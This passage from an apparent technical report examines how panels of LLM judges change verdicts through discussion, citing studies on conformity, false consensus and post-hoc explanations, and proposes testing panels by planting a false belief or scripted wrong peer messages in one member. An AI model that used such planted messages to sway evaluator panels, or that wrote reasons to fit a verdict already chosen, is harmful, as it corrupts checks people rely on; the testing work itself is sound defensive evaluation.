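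The experiments had mixed results. This table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, when judges used discussion instead of a majority vote. LLMBar and JudgeBench test grading, while BIG-Bench tests reasoning.

| Dataset | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | +1.0 | +3.6 | +2.3 | +4.1 |
| JudgeBench | +2.1 | +0.2 | −1.9 | +1.9 |
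| BIG-Bench | +0.3 | −4.4 | −7.8 | +0.8 |

Most of these changes are small compared with the margins of error, which are 2 to 4 points on each accuracy figure, and the models are small or old. Discussion did better than the vote on the grading sets, which matter most here, but it also gave the judges more attempts at each item, which may explain some of the gain.

Discussion may be more useful when judges have to find faults than when they only vote. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had judges look for wrong steps in long solutions to competition maths problems. Each judge first made a blind list of defects, citing the step and quoting the evidence. In one version, a moderator model then called on judges in turn to defend, dispute or concede particular defects. The moderator saw the conversation but not the problem or the solution, so that it would not become an extra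 judge. In the other version, one judge checked and merged the blind lists without a debate.

A jury of three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b beat Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each judging alone, by up to 12 points. The score balances catching wrong steps against not flagging correct ones. The jury cost 15.6% as much as Opus 4.6 when its members debated and 8% when they didn't. Opus 4.6 found only 62.5% of the wrong steps, leaving many that could be caught by combining several judges' lists of errors. Merging lists that the judges made without seeing one another's could provide much of that benefit without debate.

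GPT-5.4 was the best single judge, scoring 83.9, ten points above Opus 4.6. In a discussion, a judge that far ahead can win over a mistaken majority, but it can also mislead the others when it is wrong, as the stronger models did in the panels that Nilayam and colleagues sabotaged. Wang and colleagues also count a defect as agreed if one judge raises it and nobody contests it, so a panel can accept a false defect that only one judge reported.

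Discussion can lead a panel to the worse option even when nobody copies or bluffs. Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, model jurors rather than language models. Each juror supports whichever option is favoured by more of the evidence they know. In their example, five pieces of evidence favour option A and four favour option B. Two jurors each know two pieces for A and one for B, while the third knows one for A and two for B. The first vote is two to one for A, the better option. Only jurors who disagree with the majority speak, so the third reveals the two pieces for B. The other two now each know two pieces for A and three for B, so they switch, and the panel unanimously supports B.

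A very large group of jurors can recover from this swing. The jurors who still support A are now in the minority, so they reveal their evidence and persuade the others to support A again. A panel of three that stops after one round may not recover. An operator can reduce the risk by asking every judge for its evidence, including those in the majority.

### Seven judges before and after discussion

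Shu ran the most detailed experiment on how discussion affects a panel's agreement. Seven models wrote 600 solutions to short programming problems, and full test suites determined which solutions were correct. Seven other models, each from a different provider, judged the code blind and then again in three rounds of discussion. In each round, a judge saw the other six verdicts, anonymized and in random order, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each.

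On 291 programs, every judge gave a readable verdict in every round.

| Round | Unanimous | Programs with a 4–3 vote | Verdicts changed since the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 39.5% | 10 | – |
| First discussion | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% |
| Second discussion | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% |
| Third discussion | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% |

Accuracy rose only slightly, from 91.8% to 92.4%. The panel corrected two wrong verdicts and made no correct ones wrong, which could easily be chance. About 93% of the rise in unanimity came in the first round, so an operator can't preserve disagreement by limiting discussion to one round.

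The blind panel was wrong on 24 programs. It was unanimous on 8 of them, and at least one judge dissented on the other 16. After the third round, the panel was wrong on 22 programs and unanimous on all of them.

Losing that dissent mattered less than it might seem, at least on these programs. The blind panel was wrong on 9.1% of the 176 programs on which it was split, compared with 7.0% of the 115 on which it was unanimous, so a split vote was a very weak sign of error. The panel was much less accurate on programs it decided by a single vote, so a close vote was a better sign, but discussion removed the close votes as well.

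When judges changed their verdicts after seeing their peers' verdicts for the first time, they nearly always joined the majority. On the 323 programs usable in the first two votes, 260 of 270 changes (96.3%) went towards the majority the judge had seen, excluding six cases where it saw a tie. The majority was right on 92% of these programs, so judges that corrected their own mistakes without regard for their peers would also have moved mostly towards the majority.

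### How much of the change is persuasion

To find out what caused the agreement, Shu repeated the first round of discussion under three other conditions, always starting from the same blind votes. The results below cover the 280 programs that were usable in every condition. The figures for real verdicts alone and for full discussion are calculated from the shares and differences that Shu reports.

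| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous | Share of the full rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (blind vote) | 43.2% | – |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69% |
| Only a request to look again | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% | 100% |

The random verdicts did not depend on the code being judged. Each fake peer had an 82% chance of calling the code correct, the same rate as the real judges, and gave a stock sentence as its reason. Unanimity still rose by 35 points, and 89.5% of the changed verdicts moved towards the random majority.

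Shu concludes that the judges followed the random verdicts they were shown, but the 89.5% is weak evidence for that. If each of six peer verdicts has an 82% chance of being "correct", a judge will see a majority for "correct" about 92% of the time, a tie 6% of the time and a majority against only 1% of the time. A judge that ignored its peers and became more lenient on a second reading would produce much the same figure. Random verdicts with a 50% chance of being "correct" would have been a better test.

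Asking the judges to look again, without mentioning any peers, produced 79.6% of the rise in agreement that followed discussion, so most of that rise would have happened without discussion. The experiment doesn't show why a second look raised agreement. The judges may have corrected careless mistakes or drifted towards the same default answer.

Showing the judges real verdicts without reasons, which let them follow the majority but not weigh its arguments, raised unanimity by another 6 points. Adding the reasons raised it by the last 4.3 points (95% interval 0.7 to 8.1), about a twelfth of the whole rise. Persuasion may not account for all of those 4.3 points, because adding reasons also makes the prompt longer.

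Given these figures, an operator can't assume that a panel converged after discussion because of good arguments, or because of bad ones. But the share of verdict changes that comes from simply reconsidering varies greatly between set-ups. When Dutta and Moharir neutrally asked GPT-4o judges to reconsider, the judges changed none of their verdicts.

Batra and colleagues also found that peers had much more influence than in Shu's panel. They had three copies of a small open model answer multiple-choice and numerical questions, with either discussion or the same number of rounds of solitary reflection. After twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of the initially divided groups were unanimous with discussion, compared with about 36% with reflection. In Shu's panel, the second look alone brought the judges to unanimity on about 71% of the programs that had divided them. Shu's judges may have converged more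 easily on their own because they had only two possible verdicts and were mostly looking at correct code.

Discussion made Batra and colleagues' models only slightly more accurate. Accuracy rose above that of the first majority vote by 1.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, and by 0.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B, though the Llama gain could be chance. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common with discussion than with reflection. On questions that initially divided the group, three models were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes after twelve rounds of discussion, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection.

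When a group split two to one and later became unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. The minority's answer or a third answer sometimes won, but discussion usually led to the answer that an initial vote would have chosen.

### Tracing a change of mind

A judge that changes its verdict usually explains why, and readers may use the explanation to assess whether the change was justified. Batra and colleagues tested whether models decide before they write such explanations. They took responses in which a model had changed its answer, removed everything the model had written, and made it answer immediately after reading its peers' messages.

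When a model changed its verdict after discussion, its immediate answer already matched the new verdict in 65.4% of cases for Qwen, 52.4% for Llama and 48.5% for Gemma. For changes after solitary reflection, the rates were only 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%. So in roughly half or more of the changes after discussion, the model seems to have switched before it wrote any reasoning. The judge may then have written its explanation to fit that decision, so an operator who wants to know whether the switch was right should check the claim about the code.

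The peers' reasoning affected the models more than their answers alone did. Seeing only a disagreeing peer's answer multiplied Qwen's odds of adopting that answer over its own by about 1.8, while seeing only the reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. Shu found that reasons added little, but Shu's judges saw at most 400 characters from each peer, while these models saw whole responses. The two studies also measured different things, and a message can shift a model's odds without changing its verdict. Persuasion may therefore be stronger in panels that exchange long arguments than it was in Shu's.

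The description of the peer also affected how likely a model was to adopt its answer. Describing the peer as having a strong record on similar questions, rather than a poor one, multiplied the odds of adoption by 1.7 to 6.7, depending on the model. Describing the peer as a professor rather than an ordinary member of the public had almost no effect on Llama and little on Qwen, but about doubled the odds for Gemma.

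The models also gave more weight to their own earlier words. Relabelling a peer's response as the model's own previous response, without changing the text, multiplied the odds of adopting its answer by 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the response to another place in the prompt made almost no difference. It is therefore safer to keep judges anonymous to one another and make sure the software never mixes up their messages. If one judge has a better record, the operator can give its blind vote more weight instead of letting the other judges decide how much to trust it.

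These models had only about 8 to 10 billion parameters and were answering questions rather than grading. Effect sizes may be quite different for a panel of leading models.

### Which judges changed their verdicts

The judges in Shu's panel differed greatly in how often they changed a verdict after first seeing their peers' verdicts. This comparison covers the 303 programs that were usable with both real and random peers.

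| Judge | Changed with real peers | Changed with random peers |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-max | 13.9% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.2% | 10.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The judges rank in the same order in both columns, apart from a tie at the top, so the flip rate looks like a stable property of each judge, at least on one set of programs. But it doesn't measure persuadability, because asking the judges to look again changed about as many verdicts across the panel as discussion did. Doubao may yield easily to its peers, or its verdicts may just be unstable. An operator can tell which by measuring each judge's flip rate without peers and subtracting it from the rate with discussion, as in the test for single judges.

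The most serious weakness in Shu's study is that 277 of the 600 programs dropped out in the first round of discussion because at least one judge gave a response that the software couldn't read. These were mostly the difficult ones. The blind panel had split four to three on 31.1% of them, compared with 3.7% of those that remained, and had been right on 70.8%, compared with 92.0%. The results therefore describe discussion of fairly easy programs. On harder ones, where the majority is wrong more often, discussion might correct more errors or entrench more of them.

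Doubao was involved in 256 of the 277 dropouts. When Shu removed it from the panel, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round. But the set of programs usable in all rounds grew only from 291 to 298, so this check provides little evidence about the difficult programs.

The length limits may also have reduced persuasion, since the judges saw only short excerpts and could write no more than 400 tokens, or about 300 words. Nearly all the evidence concerns short programs, but a smaller test on 141 maths problems had a similar result. In that test, one round raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2% and unanimous errors from 1 to 7.

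### When judges negotiate a score

A judge that finds a bug in code can prove it to the others, but an essay score is harder to prove. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested discussion between judges on 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries that people had scored from 1 to 5. They told one judge to be strict and another to be lenient, let them read each other's scores and reasons over four rounds of revision, and averaged their final scores. They compared this pair with a single judge and with three variations. The table gives averages over six small or older models.

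| Set-up | Essays: error | Essays: rank correlation | Summaries: error | Summaries: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| One strict judge | 0.973 | 0.499 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Two neutral judges in discussion | 0.733 | 0.451 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient judges in discussion | 0.935 | 0.424 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| The same pair with the numbers hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

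The error is the typical distance from the human score, so lower is better. The rank correlation measures how closely the judges' ranking of the items matches the human ranking, so higher is better. The single neutral judge did best on all four measures.

When a strict judge and a lenient judge discussed the essays, the strict judge dominated. The pair settled on an average score of 2.90, compared with 3.49 from people and 3.35 from the neutral judge. The pair's score was well below the midpoint of the scores the two judges gave alone and most of the way to the strict judge's, so the discussion did not average out their opposite biases.

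Song and colleagues blame most of the damage on the assigned roles rather than the discussion. They are right about the size of the error, but the table suggests that discussion does more damage to the ranking of the essays. Making a single judge strict lowered its rank correlation by only 0.005, while letting two neutral judges discuss lowered it by 0.053. The difference matters because adding a constant offset can fix scores that are uniformly too low, but it can't fix a wrong ranking.

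Using different models in the two roles didn't solve the problem. Gemma 3 27B alone had an error of 0.528 on the essays. When it was the lenient judge and Qwen3.5-9B was the strict one, the pair's error was 1.143. With the roles reversed, the error was 0.746. Having a good judge negotiate with a harsh one can therefore produce a much larger error than using the good judge alone.

Hiding the numbers and showing only the reasons made the results worse. Judges therefore won't necessarily reason better if they can't see one another's verdicts during discussion, although hiding verdicts might work better for a pair that the operator hasn't set up to disagree.

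### Eight model reviewers through a whole peer review

Most of these experiments cover a few rounds of one artificial task. Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested panels at every stage of scientific peer review. Up to eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. The study compared the models' judgements with the recorded human judgements from the independent reviews, the authors' rebuttal, the reviewers' discussion and the final decision.

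Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did. But all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors. Even their combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised. The models' judgements moved together through the rebuttal, the discussion and the final decision. It isn't surprising that the shared errors persisted, since reviewers can't tell one another about a weakness that none of them has noticed.

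Wei and colleagues tested six remedies, including choosing more diverse models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. A prompt line such as "think for yourself" is therefore unlikely to make judges vote independently once they have seen one another's verdicts.

According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), the models' ratings moved closer together after they read one another's reviews, but no closer to the human ratings. When nine models made final decisions from the written reviews, all nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions after reading model reviews, and on 5.8% after reading human ones. This comparison favours the human reviews because the conferences based their decisions on them. Human judgement is also an imperfect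 reference, and the study's main count of missed weaknesses does not account for problems that only the models noticed.

### Blind votes and outside checks come first

Discussion may still be worth having, particularly when judges can point to a specific fault. But it destroys information that the operator can't recover afterwards, so the order of the steps matters:

1. Collect the blind votes and save each verdict with its reasons, before asking any judge to reconsider.
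2. Run any outside check, such as a test suite or a comparison with a reference solution.
3. Let the judges discuss the items that remain in doubt, and ask each of them for evidence that the others can check.
4. Save the exposed votes separately from the blind ones.

The first step has to come before even a private second look, because a second look alone removed most of the disagreement in Shu's panel. The first step adds no work, since the judges have to form a first opinion anyway.

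Shu found that replacing one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests helped only before discussion. It changed the panel's verdict in 8 of 2,037 substitutions, and all eight changes were corrections, though they involved only two programs. After one round of discussion, which had left almost no one-vote splits, the same replacement changed no verdicts.

A better solution is to let a failed test reject a program at any stage, rather than count the check as one vote among seven. A partial pass, however, should not overturn a rejection. A program that fails a valid test is wrong, however many judges accept it, but passing some of the tests proves much less. Shu also tried letting the test result overrule the panel after discussion. This changed three verdicts, and only one became right. A program that fails part of the test suite also fails the whole suite, so the other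 two changes must have been correct rejections that were overturned because the programs passed the partial tests.

When the outside check is expensive, as with a human reviewer, the blind votes also help decide where to use it. If a reviewer had correctly settled the 98 closest votes among Shu's 600 programs, the panel's accuracy would have risen from 82.2% to about 88%. After discussion, the votes no longer showed which programs those were. Another model can't easily make up for this by reading the discussion. Shu cites a study by He and colleagues in which a model read the full debate and decided whether to overturn the majority, and only 42.7% of its reversals were improvements.

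Keeping the votes from before and after discussion also prevents a misleading report. If a panel splits four to three and then agrees unanimously after discussion, the operator should report both results, because the three switched votes are not independent confirmations.

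## Testing a panel with a planted wrong member or message

The most direct way to test how a particular panel responds when one member is wrong and the others hear from it is to make one member wrong on purpose, on items with known answers, and count how many of the panel's verdicts go wrong as a result. Testing judges one at a time and counting their shared errors don't measure this effect.

### Four runs on the same items

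Suppose judges A, B and C vote blind on a set of functions, read one another's verdicts and reasons, and vote again. To find out what happens when C is wrong, the operator runs the same functions four times:

1. **Intact run:** the panel works as usual.
2. **Neutral run:** A and B receive a message from C with no content, such as "no comment", but C's blind vote still counts.
3. **Wrong-belief run:** C receives a false belief that leads to the wrong verdict, then takes part normally.
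4. **Correct-belief run:** C receives a true belief that leads to the right verdict.

For the faulty second-largest function, a private note could give C the false belief that repeated values count separately, so that C accepts the function. A different note could give C the true belief that only distinct values count. C doesn't need to be told to deceive the others.

For each run, the operator records the majority's accuracy, the numbers of right and wrong unanimous verdicts, and each member's flips. The neutral run serves as a control, like the neutral request to reconsider in the test for single judges.

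A planted belief doesn't always take hold. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave one of three agents a false passage, and that agent opened with the intended wrong answer in only 30% to 64% of discussions. The operator should therefore check C's blind vote in the wrong-belief run. The operator can instead script C's message, which guarantees that A and B see the wrong verdict. But a script can't answer objections, so the test may understate how persuasive a real judge would be.

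If the judges always vote without seeing each other's votes or reasoning, a planted member can corrupt only its own vote. A planted message is still worth testing because every judge may read the same summary or earlier review before voting.

### Separating the lost vote from persuasion

Suppose the panel judges 200 functions. In the neutral run, A and B are both right on 130, only one is right on 60, and both are wrong on 10. C's vote decides the 60, and C gets 50 of those right, so the panel is right on 130 + 50 = 180.

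We can test the effect of a wrong member just by recounting the votes from the neutral run, keeping A's and B's votes but changing C's to the wrong one on every function. The panel is then right only where A and B are both right, which is 130 functions, 50 fewer than in the neutral run.

In the wrong-belief run, A and B also read C's argument. If C votes wrongly on every function and the panel is right on only 100, the total loss is 80 correct verdicts. C's own vote accounts for 50 of these and persuasion for the other 30.

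| | Panel right | Panel unanimously wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral run | 180 | 2 |
| Recount with C's vote made wrong | 130 | 10 |
| Wrong-belief run | 100 | 35 |

Accuracy doesn't capture all of the persuasion. On the 60 functions where only one of A and B was right, C's wrong vote already makes the panel's verdict wrong, so accuracy doesn't change if C persuades the correct judge. In this example, that happens on 21 functions, turning split verdicts into false consensus. C also persuades both A and B on 4 functions they had both judged correctly. Together with the 10 in the recount, that makes 35 cases of false consensus.

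A and B gave up 55 correct verdicts between them. If 40 of those were A's, A is the persuadable member, and replacing B would do little good.

The correct-belief run works the same way. With C always right, the recount gives 190 correct verdicts, because the panel fails only on the 10 functions where A and B are both wrong. Suppose the actual run gives 194. Persuasion then corrected 4 of the 10 wrong majority verdicts (40%), whereas in the other run it overturned 30 of the 130 correct ones (23%). This panel may therefore accept corrections more readily than errors, but ten functions are too few to be sure, since the 95% interval for the 40% runs from about 17% to 69%. The operator needs plenty of items that most of the judges get wrong.

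Doing the neutral run twice also helps. If the panel's verdicts differ on 6 of 200 functions between two identical runs, a persuasion loss of 3 can't be distinguished from that variation.

Flips should be counted separately for each judge because an average can hide them. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six judges rate the same answers with and without seeing the opinions shown to the answering agent. Seeing those opinions made their effect on the answers look larger to some judges and smaller to others, and pooling the judges could cancel out these opposite shifts.

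Members can differ just as much in how often they change other members' minds. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* reports how often each of three models cited a peer's reasoning when it changed a verdict. Qwen-VL cited GPT-4.1 (882 times) more often than Grok-4.20 (324 times). Grok was among the least accurate of the three, yet it changed its own verdict in only 1.3% of cases. The citation counts rely on the models' own explanations, which may not give the real cause of a change. Planting a wrong belief in each member in turn gives better evidence of which members can mislead which others.

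### A planted message and a majority vote

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested a planted message on a panel of six small open models. The models labelled 200 items from each of six datasets as safe or unsafe. Each model judged each item alone, then again after reading a message from six invented peers. The peers either all gave the wrong label, without reasons, or all abstained. The panel labelled an item unsafe if at least four of the six models did.

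A false alarm here is a harmless item that gets the label "unsafe".

| What the models had seen | False alarms, average model | False alarms, panel |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six peers who abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers who gave the wrong label | 87.5% | 100% |

One item asked for the best way to gut a fish. All six models called it safe when they judged it alone, and all six called it unsafe after the wrong message. Verdicts flipped even in clear cases. Among harmless items that a model had given the lowest possible severity score, 85.7% flipped, compared with 65.0% of those it had scored higher.

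The wrong message seems to raise the panel's false alarms by 78 points over the solo votes, to 100%, but 21 of those points also appeared in the control with silent peers. Two models account for much of that 21-point rise. On the three datasets for which Hu and Qu give the figures, OLMo-2-7B called every item unsafe after reading six abstentions, and gemma-2-9B called nearly every item unsafe. An operator who saw this in a neutral run should replace both models before testing anything else.

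Hu and Qu also varied the number of peers who gave the wrong label, using four of the models and two datasets. With a single wrong peer, the share of correct "safe" verdicts that flipped rose by about 12 percentage points on average. This average understates how much one wrong peer can matter, because two of the models already flipped on every item with silent peers and could not get worse. For the other two, one wrong peer raised the rate from 6% to 29% and from 44% to 78%.

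### Why voting amplified the error

As Condorcet's theorem implies, a majority vote increases errors when each judge is usually wrong. If six independent judges each raise a false alarm on 87.5% of harmless items, at least four of them will do so on 97% of those items. Hu and Qu repeated this calculation with each model's own false-alarm rate and got 100%, which matched what they observed. For example, five models that called every harmless item unsafe and a sixth that did so a quarter of the time would average 87.5%, but the sixth would lose every vote.

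So it was enough for the message to make most of the models wrong on most items. It did not also have to make their errors more correlated. A smaller panel would not have helped, since the false alarm rate was between 99.6% and 100% across all 20 possible panels of three.

On harmful items, where the wrong label was "safe", the average model's miss rate rose from 8.2% to 22.1%. The panel's rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%, because most of the models resisted and outvoted the rest.

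When a message disagreed with the verdict a model had given with silent peers, pushes towards "unsafe" succeeded 75% of the time and pushes towards "safe" 17%. The gap partly reflects which models were in each group. OLMo and gemma accounted for nearly half of the attempts to push a verdict towards "safe", and none of those succeeded. Without these two models, the 17% rises to about 30% and the 75% hardly changes, so the difference is still large. A test should plant errors in both directions, because an operator who planted only messages saying "safe" would have concluded that this panel was robust.

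The test should also vary who the message claims to come from. Six peers never persuaded gemma to call an unsafe item safe, but a message from one supposed senior reviewer persuaded it on 33% of the harmful items gemma had first judged correctly. The same message changed 99% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct verdicts and none of Mistral-7B's.

### How far this applies to better models

The six models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters and are now old. Hu and Qu ran a smaller test on four proprietary OpenAI models, with up to 40 harmless items from each of three datasets, and the results varied widely:

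| Model | Correct "safe" verdicts that flipped after six wrong peers |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% to 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8% to 20% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12% to 58% |

When their peers were silent, all four models flipped on fewer than 10% of items. None is a leading model, but the newest was more susceptible than the one before it on two of the three datasets. An operator therefore can't assume a later release will be safer.

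Larger models seem to resist peer influence better. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), when seven peers all gave a wrong answer, models with at most 4 billion parameters conformed 27.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% for models with at least 27 billion. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) showed 13 models how often earlier agents had recommended each of 48 songs. All 13 followed the crowd to some extent, but reasoning models and those with higher capability scores generally did so less. Choosing songs has no right answer, so this is only indirect evidence about judges.

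Telling a model to think independently is a weak remedy. Hu and Qu gave Qwen2.5-7B this instruction after the planted messages had changed its verdicts, and the instruction restored 44% of the changed verdicts.

### Whether one correct member protects the others

The planted messages in these experiments were unanimous. On a real panel, a judge that hears one wrong peer may also hear a correct one, which often helps. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), models made about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions when their peers were unanimously wrong as when the peers were divided.

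How much one correct peer helps depends on the model and the format. *LLMs Trust Their Own* replaced some of the seven wrong peers with correct ones. Large models conformed less to the wrong peers with each replacement. Small and medium models conformed slightly more after the first replacement and didn't improve much until the correct peers were close to a majority.

In *Not Just RLHF* (2026), how often a model gave in to wrong peers depended on the role in which their opinions appeared. When they appeared as a user's messages, the model gave in about 80% of the time if the peers were unanimously wrong, but only 20% of the time if one of six was correct. When they appeared as the output of an assistant or a tool, the model tended to give in once most of the peers were wrong, even if one was correct. The planted message should therefore reach the judges in the same role and format as a real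 judge's message.

The evidence also conflicts on whether errors spread more easily than corrections. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) compared unanimous peers with divided ones and found that unanimously wrong peers increased harmful revisions much more than unanimously correct peers increased useful ones. Guerra and colleagues found a similar imbalance. But on a set of commonsense questions, Becker and colleagues found that one correctly informed agent produced 48% to 81% of the improvement that three produced, while one misinformed agent produced only 25% to 28% of the damage that three did. Since the imbalance can go either way, an operator needs both the wrong-belief run and the correct-belief run.

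### When a vote beats discussion, and when it doesn't

Becker and colleagues compared voting with discussion when some agents had false information. Their agents answered commonsense, factual and moral questions rather than grading answers, so the results are only suggestive for judges. Each group had three copies of one open model: Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B. One, two or all three agents read a short false passage, with no warning that it might be wrong and no instruction to mislead anyone.

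As a baseline, the researchers took a majority vote over three separate answers from the same model, with the same number of them based on the false passage. Like the recount in the worked example, this vote measures how much the false passage harms the result without any persuasion.

With one misinformed agent, discussion was never significantly better than voting without discussion. On the moral questions it was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 percentage points when the discussion ended in a vote. Two sound votes can outvote a mistaken one, but discussion gives the misinformed agent a chance to change the other agents' minds.

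With two or three misinformed agents, the advantage usually shifted from voting to discussion. A vote then mostly confirms the error, while discussion recovered up to 24 points of accuracy. Discussion probably helped because some agents doubted the passage and could tell the others why. On the commonsense questions, however, Llama did 7 points worse with discussion than with a vote.

An operator who expects at most one bad member should therefore prefer the vote. If the same misleading text may have reached most of the judges, discussion could help, but checking the text against an outside source would be safer.

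The misinformed agent changed its peers' answers more often because it disagreed with them far more often, not because it was more persuasive. It disagreed with a given peer 50% to 93% of the time, compared with 7% to 39% for an uninformed agent. An agent that disagreed with it was no more likely to adopt its answer than the answer of any other dissenting peer. A test that measured only how convincing each judge's arguments are would miss the effect of frequent disagreement.

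Speaking order mattered too. The other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. If a panel's judges speak in turn, the operator should run the test with the misinformed judge in each position, or have the judges send their messages at the same time.

Becker and colleagues also tested a defence, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy after a vote by up to 18 points, and it did no significant harm when the passage was true. With only one misinformed agent, it helped in some cases. Adding an agent to list unsupported claims just before the vote never helped. All these figures come from passages that two of the three tested models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, had confirmed as misleading, so ordinary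 false information would probably do less damage.

Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) report in *When collaboration fails* that one agent trying to mislead the others lowered accuracy by 10% to 40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%.

### Correct and mistaken minorities

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) planted beliefs in every member of a panel. Each judge had to choose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The judge's instructions gave it either a correct or a mistaken general belief about that subject. The judges read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, voted, discussed the question among themselves and then voted again.

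The panels had three or seven members, and one side always began with one more member than the other. Every judge in the uniform panels was Claude Sonnet 4. The diverse panels drew on five models from three companies.

Judges in the minority tended to conform. In uniform panels of three, 25.1% of minority judges switched during the discussion, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 53.8% of minority judges switched. Whether the correct or the mistaken minorities gave way more often depended on the mix of models:

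| Panel | Correct minority judges that switched | Mistaken minority judges that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, correct judges gave way more often than mistaken ones, even though they had reported slightly more confidence. Mistaken judges gave way more often in the diverse panels, as an operator would want. The difference between uniform and diverse panels is statistically clear only with seven judges. The diverse judges also had invented personal backgrounds that the uniform ones lacked, so the mix of models may not be the cause of the difference. Carro and colleagues call all their panel results preliminary.

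Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in the diverse panels of seven and slightly lowered it in the uniform ones. These figures are low because half the panels were designed to start with a mistaken majority. Requiring a consensus did the most harm, lowering accuracy from 92.6% to 81.9% in panels whose majority started with the correct belief.

Going from three judges to seven brought no significant improvement under any rule, but the larger panels also had more mistaken members, with splits of four to three instead of two to one. For an operator with a single bad judge, the same change would reduce the share of bad judges from one in three to one in seven. That is a much better position, but this experiment didn't test it.

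### Jurors that would not move

The jury simulation in *12 Angry AI Agents* had almost the opposite result. In most runs, eleven of the twelve jurors began by voting guilty and one by voting not guilty, as in the film. Seventeen of the 18 runs ended without a unanimous verdict. GPT-4o juries changed about one vote per run. Llama-4-Scout juries changed two on average, or six when instructed to weigh all the evidence fairly and not to cling to their first instinct.

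The jurors' assigned roles probably explain much of this stubbornness. Each juror played a character from the film, with biases and usually a starting vote, so a juror that didn't change its vote may have been staying in character. Carro and colleagues also assigned beliefs to their judges, but told them to change their minds if they met strong enough reasons. The simulation covers only two models, with three runs for each version, so it can't show that models in general are hard to persuade. GPT-4o was one of the two judges that reversed about half of their verdicts when Dutta and Moharir challenged them.

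A planted member can keep its verdict for the same reason, so an operator learns little when it does. The useful evidence is whether the members that received no planted belief change their verdicts.

### Keeping the test the same as the real panel

Small differences in what a judge sees can greatly change how often it gives in to a wrong answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had four models answer factual questions and then read the same wrong answer from three scripted peers. The models gave in at rates from 8% for Qwen3.5-4B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. When Qwen3.5-4B could not see its own first answer, its rate rose to 89%.

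A panel's software may or may not show each judge its own blind verdict when it asks for the exposed vote. If the test version shows the verdict and the working version doesn't, the panel could seem hard to persuade in testing but be persuaded in almost every case in actual use.

The number of planted peers also matters. One peer swayed Ni and Zou's models on at most 10% of questions, while three peers swayed some of them far more often. In a panel of three with one bad member, each of the other two is exposed to only one wrong peer, but a summary such as "all previous reviewers accepted this" may sway them as much as several peers would. If the working panel uses such summaries, the operator should plant a false one.

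## Deciding when agreement can be accepted without a check

Many operators accept whatever the judges agree on and send only the disagreements to a human reviewer or a stronger model. This saves effort, but it can't catch false consensus, because a unanimous verdict never triggers the check.

Suppose a panel grades 1,000 functions, of which 100 are wrong, and unanimously accepts 8 of the wrong ones. A perfect reviewer who checks only the split votes will correct every mistake among them but miss those 8. If the panel discusses its grades first, the reviewer may catch nothing, since every error left in Shu's panel after three rounds of discussion was unanimous.

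Asking more models may not produce the missing disagreement. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the median of three ordinary LLM judges repeated 73 of 84 confident errors by Decider, another typed decision model.

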